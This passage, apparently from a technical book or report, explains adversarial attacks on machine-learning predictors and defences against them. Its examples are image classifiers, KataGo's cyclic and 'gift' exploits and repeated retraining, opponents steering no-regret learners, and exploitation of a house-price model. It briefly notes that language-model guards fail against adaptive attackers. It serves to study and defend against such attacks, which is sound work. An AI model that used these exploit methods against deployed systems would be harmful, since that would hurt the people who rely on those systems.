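For a large network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training program approximates it. For an image, it finds which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, makes those changes, moves the result back into S(x) if it falls outside, and repeats. Then it adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of ways to adapt existing image models, uses ten of these steps per image, so training takes about ten times as much computation. In a game, the inner problem takes far longer because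 an opponent has to be trained against the frozen victim before the victim can learn from it.

Retraining protects the victim only against the influence that S(x) contains. If the lender's search can raise scores but can't tick the referral box, retraining will move the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 and a second search will find nothing. But all the unqualified applicants can still get in by ticking the box.

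S(x) can also contain changes that no real opponent would make. Suppose the search moves each score up or down by 0.1, whichever causes a mistake, as the image methods would. Every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 then gets 20 per cent of decisions wrong, so training does not favour 0.6, the cut-off that works against applicants who want to be accepted.

Where both sides can gain from cooperating, these unrealistic moves include self-sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues therefore apply their rationality constraint during training too, so the victim practises only against strategies that would make sense with some partner. In a small example like the corridor, the only stable outcome is for the victim to choose each side half the time.

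### Gains and losses in image classification

For images, researchers can define S(x) precisely, usually by limiting the size of the change. A common limit lets each pixel change by at most 4/255 of its full range. Other limits restrict the total change across the image, so an opponent can alter a few pixels a lot.

More training against a set of opponents helps a predictor against opponents in that set. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares three related models that answer questions about pictures. Robustness to altered images was low in the model with no adversarial training, medium in the one with some, and high in the one with the most.

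Training against one kind of change can also protect against others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested 240 combinations of starting model, loss and training procedure on each of six datasets. The models trained only against the per-pixel limit, but the tests also covered two other limits and everyday damage such as blur, snow and compression. On two of the datasets, the best combinations stayed above 80 per cent accuracy on every kind of change, which is high for this field.

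On the other four datasets, even the best combination fell short of that on at least one test. The best combination overall averaged about 66 per cent across all datasets and tests, including those on unaltered pictures. Some of the shortfall may come from datasets that are hard even without interference, but a victim can't assume that protection against one kind of change will protect against the others.

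The size of the change matters as much as the kind, because an opponent has no reason to stay within the size that a benchmark uses. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of comparing models at a single size. They plot the share of pictures a model still gets right as the permitted change grows. These curves can cross, so a model that leads at the standard size may trail at a larger one. Varying the size under one type of limit moved 17 defences for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, at least five places in the ranking. Under another type, all ten models for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, moved at least two places.

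The obvious response is to train against a wider set of opponents, but this may make the predictor worse on ordinary cases. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) includes two networks with the same architecture. The one trained against attacks under a single type of limit got 8,706 of 10,000 unaltered pictures right, and the one trained against three types got 8,174. The networks also differed in training method, so the wider set may not explain the whole gap of about five percentage points.

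### KataGo's first repair

Defending a predictor should be easier in Go, because the rules fix what an opponent can do and learning to resist an exploit needn't conflict with playing well. KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups also gave defenders a clear target. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for these reasons and tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

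KataGo's developers had already begun the first of them in mid-December 2022, when they started 0.08 per cent of its self-play training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. As people online found other versions of the attack, the developers added positions from those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

The old opponent's results got steadily worse. Wang and colleagues tested it against a May 2023 version of KataGo, which had had five months of this training. The opponent won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8 per cent) when KataGo used 11 search visits per move, and none of 50 when it used 32.

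This opponent won none of its 50 games, which shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its true win rate at this setting was below about 7 per cent. Getting that limit below 1 per cent would take nearly 370 games without the opponent winning. Neither this result nor the passing opponent's 1,000 defeats sets a limit on how often a different opponent would win.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the old opponent's training, this time against the repaired program. After another 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), the opponent won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than at 32, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The opponent still relied on ring-shaped groups, but built them slightly differently.

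### New opponents for later versions

KataGo's developers kept training it on cyclic positions, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest version from December 2023, after a year of this training. One new opponent, which didn't use rings, beat it in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the researchers consider KataGo superhuman. Training this opponent took only 6 per cent as much compute as training KataGo.

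Tseng and colleagues call its strategy the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones. It then needs to capture one stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that move, so a group of the opponent's stones that had been effectively dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches further ahead.

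Another opponent, which did use rings, won 65 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the version from May 2024, the cyclic opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3 per cent, and the gift opponent lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

That repair also protected KataGo only against the opponents it had seen in training. Tseng and colleagues took the opponent that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring, and beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

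### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers gave these attacks only a small share of the training, since they mainly wanted a strong player. Tseng and colleagues made robustness the priority in their second defence and automated the loop. In each round, they trained the victim until its results against the latest opponent stopped improving. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against that opponent and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. They then froze the victim and trained the opponent to beat it again.

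After nine rounds, the victim usually beat every opponent it had trained against when it used at least 16 visits of search, losing only a few per cent of those games. With less search it remained vulnerable, and even with more it rarely won every game against opponents that amateurs can beat.

To test the final victim, Tseng and colleagues trained opponents it had never met:

| Opponent | How it began | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
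|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" | From an early opponent that hadn't yet learned to use rings | 81% | 4% |
| "Stall" | From the original cyclic opponent | 91% | 5% |
| Ninth-round | From the previous round's opponent | not given | 59% |

In Go, stones are in "atari" when the other player can capture them on the next move. All three opponents used rings, though the first began without them. The ninth-round opponent still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

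Training the atari opponent took less than 5 per cent of the compute that went into the final victim. This comparison makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because most of the victim's total is KataGo's original training. The attacks and retraining that turned the original KataGo into the final victim took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the atari opponent took 1,401, about a fifth as much.

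Retraining also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both versions used 4,096 search visits, the original won 66 per cent of games against the one retrained for nine rounds.

### A different kind of network

The third defence tested whether KataGo's use of a convolutional network caused its vulnerability. This type of network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which would fail on large groups.

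Tseng and colleagues replaced the program's network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the new program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. After they retrained the original cyclic opponent against it, the program lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Even before retraining, the opponent won 2.5 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits, although the opponent plays too badly to beat amateurs.

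This victim had only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than KataGo, so it is a weaker test of what transformers can do. But the result shows that non-convolutional networks can also have this weakness. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn what makes a ring vulnerable.

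### Whether retraining works or only raises the price

These results may mean that the defences fail to generalise. A person who understands why a ring is vulnerable can defend against all the variants, and Tseng and colleagues report that amateurs can do so virtually every time. The retrained programs saw many examples and still lost to rings of a slightly different shape. They evidently learned to handle particular attacks without learning why rings are vulnerable.

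*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for the guards that protect language models. These guards can stop nearly all attacks from a fixed set but do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

The other reading is that retraining makes exploitation more expensive, which may be enough. Wang and colleagues found that, per point of win rate, the opponent needed more compute against the repaired KataGo than against the original. They think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make an exploit too costly to find. Tseng and colleagues' figures let us compare the cyclic attacks at 4,096 visits:

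| Victim | Training against the attack | Opponent's total training, in GPU-days | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 2,223 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months | 3,378 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year | 4,476 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years | 3,671 | 75% |
| Victim from the nine rounds | Nine rounds | 7,337 | 59% |

Every retrained victim took more compute to attack than the original, and none lost as often. But the compute needed did not keep rising across the versions of KataGo itself. The May 2024 version had trained against the attack for longest, yet it lost more often than its predecessor did, and to an opponent trained with less compute. This may be partly luck, since Tseng and colleagues think the predecessor's opponent, from December 2023, happened to settle on a strategy that was hard to improve.

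The totals also overstate the compute the next attacker needs, because they include the training of earlier opponents, and anyone who has a copy of one can start from there. Excluding that earlier training, the attack on the May 2024 version took 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train that version.

The nine rounds are the best evidence that retraining makes the victim harder to exploit. Both newly trained opponents won at least 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but 5 per cent or less at 4,096. The opponent that did well at 4,096 had trained alongside the victim in every round, and an outsider couldn't repeat that unless the defender released the intermediate versions. Retraining combined with a lot of search therefore seems to offer real but incomplete protection against an outsider with a limited budget, although a victim that has to decide quickly can't rely on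 it.

The defender also needs far more compute to find exploits than to learn to resist them. Over the nine rounds, training opponents to find exploits took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the victim. A real opponent needs to find only one exploit that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, but they think a full defence of a Go program may be possible if someone can generate a large enough variety of attacks efficiently.

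### Training against many opponents

A victim that trains only against the latest exploit can cycle through strategies that are all equally exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the victim always plays rock and the opponent learns to play paper. The victim then switches to scissors, the opponent to rock, the victim to paper and the opponent to scissors. The next retraining brings the victim back to rock.

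Keeping the old opponents prevents some of this forgetting, but doesn't by itself make the victim unexploitable. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every strategy earns 0 on average, so a victim that always plays rock gains nothing by changing. The victim must also randomise among its own past versions.

Policy-space response oracles (Lanctot et al., 2017) do this systematically. The method keeps a population of strategies for each player and records how each pair of strategies fares. From these results, it computes a mix of strategies for each player that the other can't exploit with any strategy found so far. It then trains a new best response to each mix, adds these responses to the populations and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, it ends with each player choosing each move a third of the time.

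In Go, where neither player has hidden information, a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise, but variety in training still matters. The nine-round victim kept its games from all previous rounds in its training data, which is probably partly why it could still beat the old opponents. But each of those opponents had started from the one before, and all of them used rings. The gift attack came from an opponent that started at an earlier stage of training. Training against many similar opponents is therefore a poor substitute for training against opponents with different strategies.

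Lauffer and colleagues produce that variety in games where both sides can gain by training a group of agents to do well when paired with copies of themselves and badly when paired with each other. This pushes the agents towards incompatible strategies. The rationality constraint keeps them from sabotaging the game to score badly together. They report that their methods outperform earlier ones in several cooperative games.

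The evidence that training with populations reduces exploitability in competitive games is mixed. Wang and colleagues say only that population methods may be more robust than self-play, while using more compute. In Ding's fighting-game experiment, league training made agents much stronger but hardly less exploitable, though the experiment covered only one game and the agents were fairly weak.

Other methods search directly for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing. For each decision in practice play, counterfactual regret minimisation calculates how much better each alternative would have done. It adds up these differences, called regrets, and chooses the alternatives with the largest totals more often. In a two-player game with opposed interests, the average of the strategies it has used approaches an unexploitable one. Programs built on this method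 have beaten professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to very large games. Perolat and colleagues (2022) used a different method to approximate an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Tseng and colleagues estimate that Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times the size of Go's.

Beating professionals doesn't show that a program is hard to exploit, since KataGo also beats them and can still be exploited. The limit hold'em result mentioned earlier is better evidence because it holds even against a perfect opponent. Both Go papers recommend trying population and equilibrium methods, but neither tested them on Go.

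### When to stop retraining

Without a stopping rule, a defender is likely to stop retraining when the money runs out or an opponent happens to fail. Such a failure can be misleading, as it was in Tseng and colleagues' experiment. The opponents in rounds five, six and eight did badly whenever the victim used 16 or more visits of search, so a defender who stopped at the first such failure would have declared success in round five. The ninth-round opponent later beat all of these victims, even when they used 4,096 visits. The earlier opponents had probably got stuck on poor strategies.

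A useful rule therefore starts with several opponents that the victim has never trained against, with different starting points. Opponents that began from an early stage found the gift attack and an unusual kind of ring, while most of those that still won against heavy search began from an opponent that had already mastered rings.

Each opponent also needs a stated compute budget, because progress can be sudden. The original cyclic opponent improved little for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked. Assessors who set a smaller budget would have missed it. Scionis and colleagues saw a milder version of this with images. For one type of image change, their set of attacks matched or beat the standard test on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries per image, and on all 13 with 12,000.

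Tseng and colleagues define a suitable measure, which is the least compute needed to train an opponent that reaches a chosen win rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. As with win rates, a successful attack is more informative than a failed one because it sets an upper limit on this amount, whereas a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit.

The last part of the rule compares the cost of an exploit with its value. Suppose a predictor as exploitable as the nine-round victim is used to protect payments. Suppose also that a GPU-day costs $50, each successful case earns the opponent $1,000, and the exploit would be detected after 200 cases.

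| | Cost of the opponent | Wins | Value over 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari opponent, victim at 512 visits | $70,000 | 81% | $162,000 |
| Atari opponent, victim at 4,096 visits | $70,000 | 4% | $8,000 |
| Ninth-round opponent, victim at 4,096 visits | $367,000 | 59% | $118,000 |

At 512 visits, the exploit earns twice what it costs, so the victim should keep retraining or change how it uses the predictor. At 4,096 visits, neither known opponent is worth training for a single attacker. But several people can share an opponent once it has been trained. If four people shared the ninth-round opponent and each got through 200 cases before anyone noticed, they would spend $367,000 and gain $472,000. Some exploits also need no computer once discovered. A Go expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand.

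The victim can reasonably stop retraining when several fresh opponents have failed to find an exploit, each with a budget well above an exploit's total value to everyone who might use it. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the predictor or the amount of search. If it can't test with budgets that large, it should assume that an exploit exists and limit the damage it could do.

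## Letting the predictor learn while it is in use

An opponent that finds an exploit against a frozen predictor can keep using it until someone changes the predictor. A predictor that keeps learning while in use may correct the error on its own after a few losses. But it learns from cases that the opponent helped to choose, so the opponent gains some control over its later predictions. Whether continued learning makes the victim safer depends on the game and on how the victim learns.

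### The repeated game

Game theorists model this as a two-player game repeated for T rounds. In each round, both players choose an action at the same time, and each gets a payoff that depends on both choices. The victim follows a learning algorithm, and the opponent plans ahead.

Most of the theory concerns no-regret learners. The victim's regret is

regret = (total payoff from playing the best single action in every round) − (the victim's actual total)

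with the opponent's moves held as they were. A no-regret learner keeps its average regret per round close to zero in a long enough game, whatever the opponent does. One common algorithm, multiplicative weights, plays each action with a probability that rises exponentially with what the action would have earned so far.

Learning changes who leads. A frozen victim commits first and the opponent responds, as applicants respond to the lender's cut-off. A learning victim responds to what the opponent has been doing, so the opponent can lead by sticking to a fixed mix of actions, α. The most it can earn per round in this way is its Stackelberg value:

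V = max over α of u_O(α, b), where b is the victim's best response to α

Here u_O is the opponent's average payoff. If several responses are equally good for the victim, the definition uses the one that is best for the opponent.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that the opponent can secure nearly V per round against any no-regret learner, provided the victim has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. The opponent plays the mix that would earn it V, shifted slightly so that the response it wants is the victim's only best response. Any other response lowers the victim's payoff by at least a fixed amount. If the victim chose other responses in a fixed share of the rounds, its regret would grow in proportion to T, so a no-regret learner must almost always choose the response the opponent wants.

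### When interests are opposed

In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the opponent can't get more than V per round in the long run against a no-regret victim. The shares of rounds in which the opponent played each action form a mixed strategy. The victim earns almost as much as the best single response to that strategy would have earned. The opponent gets the rest, which in the long run is at most what the strategy earns against a best response, and that is never more than V. In these games V equals the value v from the definition of exploitability, so the opponent gains nothing by leading.

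Rock-paper-scissors shows how much learning can help. The earlier victim that slightly favours rock loses 0.1 per game to an opponent who always plays paper, however long they play. Suppose it used multiplicative weights instead. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, give two bounds that together limit the opponent's total winnings to

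log(m)/η + ηT/2

where m is the number of actions the victim has and η sets how strongly it reacts to past payoffs. With three actions and the best η, this is about 1.5 × √T. Over 10,000 games, the learner loses at most about 150 and the frozen victim loses 1,000. Over 100 games, the learner could lose up to 15 and the frozen victim loses only 10. The learner's guarantee becomes the better of the two after about 220 games. If the frozen victim's exploitability were 0.01, that would take about 22,000 games, and a victim that already plays each move a third of the time has no reason to learn at all.

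The guarantee is also relative only to the actions on the victim's list, so a lender that learned its cut-off this way could have no regret and still accept everyone who ticks the referral box.

### Building up a history and profiting from it

Deng and colleagues show that when both sides can gain or lose together, the opponent can sometimes earn much more than V against a mean-based learner, which mostly plays whichever action would have had the highest total payoff so far. If an action's total past payoff is more than γT below another's, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, which shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Multiplicative weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based.

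The proof uses a small game. The opponent's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0.1 stands for an arbitrarily small number.

| | Victim plays Left | Victim plays Mid | Victim plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the victim plays Right. If the opponent committed to playing Bottom more than half the time, the victim's best response would be Mid, and the opponent would lose 2 per round. If it committed to playing Bottom half the time or less, no response by the victim would give the opponent more than 0 on average, so V is 0.

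The two now play 1,000 rounds. The opponent plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The victim always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The middle columns show what each action would have earned the victim up to that point.

| After | Left | Mid | Right | Victim's choice in this stretch | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds of Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
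| 50 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 450 more rounds of Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

Mid is the right response to Bottom, but it fell 500 points behind in the first phase and needs the rest of the game to catch up. Meanwhile, the victim plays Right and the opponent collects 2 per round. The opponent's average of 0.9 approaches 1 as the 0.1 gets smaller and the game gets longer.

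The victim earned 0 in total, and no single action played in every round would have earned more, so its records would show zero regret. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues from the same game that an exploitable learner doesn't necessarily have regret. That is correct, but it makes low regret a poor sign of safety. Here, the victim would have earned 450 from round 551 onwards by playing Mid.

Freezing could have been better or worse, depending on which action the victim was frozen on. An opponent would earn 2 per round from the victim if that action was Right and nothing if it was Left.

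The same kind of exploitation works in auctions. Assos and colleagues describe a result by Braverman and colleagues (2018), in which a seller repeatedly auctions an item to one buyer. If the buyer bids with a standard mean-based algorithm, the seller can take nearly all the value the trade creates.

### A stronger guarantee

The victim in the small game could have found its mistake by looking only at the 450 rounds in which it played Right. The opponent played Bottom in all of them, so Mid would have earned 450 more. Swap regret adds up such missed gains:

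swap regret = sum over actions b of ( what the best replacement would have earned in the rounds where the victim played b − what b earned in them )

The swap regret here is 450, although the ordinary regret is 0. A no-swap-regret learner keeps its average swap regret close to zero in a long game, so it would have had to switch from Right to Mid well before the end. The opponent loses 2 in every round that the learner plays Mid.

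Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent can't earn more than V per round against such a learner in the long run. Each action that the victim played often must be nearly a best response to the opponent's average move over the rounds in which the victim played it. Otherwise, another response would have done clearly better in those rounds, and the victim would have swap regret. By the definition of V, the opponent therefore earned no more than about V per round in those rounds.

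A victim with only two actions gets this protection from any no-regret algorithm. The gain from swapping each action for the other equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second, and a no-regret algorithm keeps both small. A lender choosing between two cut-offs is therefore protected, but if it adds a third it needs the stronger guarantee of no swap regret. Blum and Mansour (2005) showed how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with that guarantee.

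*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the cap can take effect very slowly, and that it requires a still stronger condition in games with private information or several moves in sequence. Many real interactions have both features. Researchers have extended the cap to some harder cases. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that stays within the victim's limited budget and holds any opponent to a budget-adjusted Stackelberg value plus a total that grows only with √T.

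### What the opponent has to know

To lead the victim, the opponent must know which response the victim will prefer, which depends on the victim's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study an opponent that doesn't know those payoffs. They construct two games in which the opponent's payoffs are the same but the victim's differ. For every method the opponent might use, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of V by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. Such a victim can keep the opponent from learning the victim's payoffs while giving up too little to count as regret.

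This is less protection than it seems, because the learner in the proof depends on the opponent's method, while a real victim usually runs a standard algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also show that the opponent needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of the victim's payoffs, provided it can get one in a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero as play continues. The opponent then commits to a mixed strategy with a safety margin, so that the response it wants is the victim's best even if the estimate is slightly off.

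The paper shows how the opponent can estimate the victim's payoffs in two cases. In the first, the victim has two actions and every update raises its payoff. In the second, the victim uses mirror ascent, a standard gradient method, with step sizes the opponent knows. The paper notes that most existing no-regret algorithms behave much like one of these. Many victims' payoffs are not secret, so the opponent may not need to estimate them.

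An opponent also benefits from knowing the victim's algorithm. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an opponent that receives advice about that algorithm. The opponent can do no better than its Stackelberg strategy against a no-swap-regret learner, but it may be able to do better if the learner has only the weaker no-regret guarantee. A victim using such an algorithm therefore has more reason to keep it private.

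### How hard the best plan is to compute

A mean-based victim's next move depends almost entirely on the running totals of its actions, so Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's problem as steering a point whose coordinates are those totals. They left open how to compute the best route. Assos and colleagues gave the first evidence that computing it is hard, but their proof depends on whether the opponent can earn all T points or at most T − 1.

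*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves a much larger gap between the opponent's best plan and the plans it can compute efficiently. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always find a plan that earns within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one. This holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the opponent knows the learner's algorithm exactly and can randomise.

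In the game they construct, the opponent raises the victim's total for some action and then exploits this, much as in the small game above. The victim also has "alarm" actions, which become attractive if the opponent has raised the totals for two conflicting actions. To plan well, the opponent has to find a large set of actions with no conflicts between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

A victim shouldn't rely on this as a defence. The paper emphasizes that the result is a worst case for specially constructed games, whose size grows with the number of rounds. The loss in the proof is also small, at most 1/48 per round when the opponent's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Most importantly, an opponent can profit without finding the best plan. For example, the plan of 500 rounds of Top and 500 of Bottom required no search.

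Planning is easy in zero-sum games. If the opponent plays its best response to the victim's current probabilities in every round, its payoff will fall short of the best plan's by at most the victim's regret bound. But in these games the opponent can gain little beyond the value of the game.

### Victims that model the opponent

No-regret algorithms work without any model of the opponent. Adversarial risk analysis takes the other approach, in which one player forecasts the other's moves and treats them as uncertain. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, applied it to Q-learning, a method that updates an estimate of each action's long-run reward after every round. Ordinary Q-learning treats the opponent as part of a fixed environment, which goes wrong when the opponent is learning too. Their victim instead estimates a reward Q(a, b) for each pair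 of its own action a and the opponent's action b, and values a at

sum over b of p(b) × Q(a, b)

where p(b) is its forecast of the opponent's move.

How a player forecasts depends on its level of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't reason about its opponent. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level 0 and forecasts from the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. A level-2 player assumes it faces a level-1 learner. It simulates that learner, including the learner's model of the level-2 player, and responds to the move it predicts the learner will make next.

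One of the test games was Chicken, with the opponent's payoff again first:

| | Victim yields | Victim holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent yields | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Opponent holds firm | 1, −2 | −4, −4 |

When both players used ordinary Q-learning, they never settled. When the victim instead forecast the opponent's actions from past frequencies, it settled on holding firm, and the opponent, still using ordinary Q-learning, learned to yield. The victim then earned 1 per round and the opponent −2. With the same change in Stag Hunt, a coordination game, the players reached the outcome worth 2 to each, while two ordinary Q-learners kept drifting between that outcome and one worth 1.

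The result reversed when Gallego and colleagues used a more capable opponent, WoLF-PHC, which adapts faster when it is losing. This opponent exploited the level-1 victim in Chicken. A level-2 victim did better than it, but the level-2 method assumes each player can see the rewards the other has received. A bank can't see a fraudster's profits, so it would have to guess them.

### When the assumed opponent is wrong

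In another of their experiments, the opponent played tit for tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, always copying the victim's previous move. One victim looked only at overall move frequencies. It kept learning throughout, but its model couldn't represent its own influence on the opponent, so it never learned to cooperate. The two ended up defecting, which is worth −2 per round to each. A victim whose model included the previous moves learned to cooperate, which is worth −1.

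*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) acknowledges that a victim usually doesn't know what type of opponent it faces. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues address this problem by keeping several models of the opponent and shifting weight towards those that predict it best. They report that their approach is robust when a model is misspecified.

In Chicken, for example, the victim should hold firm only if it thinks the opponent will yield more than two thirds of the time. Suppose it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the opponent is a type that yields nine times in ten, and a 20 per cent chance that it is a type that never yields. The overall chance of yielding is 72 per cent, so the victim holds firm. If the opponent also holds firm, both get −4. That one observation cuts the probability of the yielding type to 29 per cent, and the victim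 yields from then on. With a single fixed model, the victim would have kept holding firm and losing 4 per round.

A clever opponent can exploit a predictor that learns while it is in use. An opponent of the yielding type that holds firm once gets −4 instead of −2, but then gets 1 per round from a victim that now predicts it will never yield. So whenever the victim forecasts from the opponent's past behaviour, the opponent can use that behaviour to influence the victim. Gradually forgetting old observations, which Gallego and colleagues tried in a related game, helps the victim notice a real change sooner, but it probably also lets an opponent replace its record at a smaller loss.

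### Victims adapted to opponents with new abilities

Sometimes the opponent gains a new action. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) studied this in a simulated company network. The victim was a program that monitors the network, sets decoys and restores machines, and the opponent tried to disrupt an important server. The researchers gave the opponent two new actions. One floods machines with traffic, and the other breaks into them with a 10 per cent chance of detection, compared with 95 per cent for the old method.

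They trained opponents against two strong victims, rewarding the opponents for each stage of progress towards the server. The two scripted opponents that the victims had trained against never disrupted the server. A newly trained opponent disrupted it in 66 per cent of time steps against the victim that had won a public competition, even without the new actions. An opponent trained on the competition's reward did so in only 3 per cent, so a weaker search would have made this victim look almost safe.

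The researchers then retrained the other victim, KEEP, against a mixture of its new opponent and the scripted ones. The table gives the victim's average reward per episode (less negative is better) and, in brackets, the share of time steps in which the opponent disrupted the server.

| Opponent's new actions | New opponent, original victim | New opponent, adapted victim | Scripted opponent, original victim | Scripted opponent, adapted victim |
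|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) | −14.9 (0%) | −17.8 (0%) |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) | −14.9 (0%) | −19.1 (0%) |
| Stealth | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) | −14.9 (0%) | −24.9 (0%) |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) | −14.9 (0%) | −21.2 (0%) |

Potteiger and colleagues call the loss against the scripted opponents marginal. It reaches two thirds of the original penalty in the stealth case, but it is far smaller than the gain against the new opponent. By these figures, adaptation is a net benefit if the new opponent appears in more than about 1.4 per cent of episodes.

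The study doesn't show how long the benefit would last. The researchers don't report training new opponents against the adapted victim, and newly trained opponents defeated the retrained versions of KataGo. They also designed the rewards by hand, which takes expertise, and left continual learning for future work. They tested a scheduled update, in which the victim learns in a simulator and real opponents have no influence on what it learns.

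### Choosing between freezing, scheduled updates and continual learning

Freezing the predictor makes the most sense when new opponents with ample resources have found little to exploit, or when the victim will play too few rounds to learn much. It also suits a victim whose opponents are learning. In Chicken, a victim known to hold firm earns 1 per round against an opponent that adapts, while a victim that adapts to a firm opponent gets −2.

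Continual learning suits a victim that makes many small decisions, sees the results quickly and can survive individual losses, since the guarantees cover only long-run averages. If the victim's and opponent's interests are directly opposed, any no-regret algorithm will do. Otherwise the victim should use a no-swap-regret algorithm, and it still needs to have an effective response available. Continual learning is a bad choice if the opponent can falsify the feedback, because updating then exposes the victim to data poisoning as well.

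Scheduled updates fit the cases in between, where opponents occasionally gain new abilities and the victim can test each version before release. But updating less often doesn't by itself stop an opponent from building up a false history. Suppose the victim in the small game starts with Left and reconsiders only every 100 rounds, each time picking the action with the best record so far. The opponent still earns 800 instead of 900. An organisation that retrains on all its past data and keeps whichever rule scores best does much the same thing. It should also train and test the new version against simulated opponents, as Potteiger and colleagues did, since past data can't contain attacks an opponent is holding back.

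The lender should update its predictor on a schedule rather than continually, because its loans take months to go bad and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can keep the cut-off fixed for a year, then measure the applicants' reach again, look for new channels and test the next cut-off before publishing it.

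## Detecting exploitation in use and limiting the loss

An opponent can wait until testing is over to attack, so even a well-tested predictor may fail in use. The victim has to notice the exploitation and keep its losses small until it does. Ordinary accuracy checks are little help, because a predictor that is accurate on random cases can still be wrong on the cases an opponent chooses.

### A price model that is right on average

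Suppose a company buys houses and offers whatever its model estimates each house is worth. The estimates are right on average, with a standard error of 5 per cent. Sellers know the true value of their houses and accept only offers above it. Half of the offers are too high, so half of the sellers accept. The company buys only houses it has overvalued, so its errors don't cancel out, and it overpays by 4 per cent on average.

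If the company takes c points off every offer, sellers accept only when the model's error is larger than c. The average overpayment is then

σ × φ(c/σ) / (1 − Φ(c/σ)) − c

where σ is the standard error, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point and Φ is the share of the curve to its left.

| Change to every offer | Sellers who accept | Average overpayment on completed deals | Average loss per offer made |
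|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Cut by 4 points | 21% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Cut by 10 points | 2% | 1.9% | 0.04% |

Cutting offers by 4 points doesn't remove a 4 per cent overpayment, because sellers whose houses the model overvalued slightly now refuse, and those who still accept own the houses it overvalued most. The total loss falls mainly because the company buys fewer houses. No cut can produce a profit, since every seller who accepts gets more than the house is worth.

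The company can make money only if sellers will take less than full value, for instance to sell quickly. If sellers accept any offer above 95 per cent of the true value and the company cuts its offers by 5 points, half accept and the company pays on average 1 per cent less than the houses are worth.

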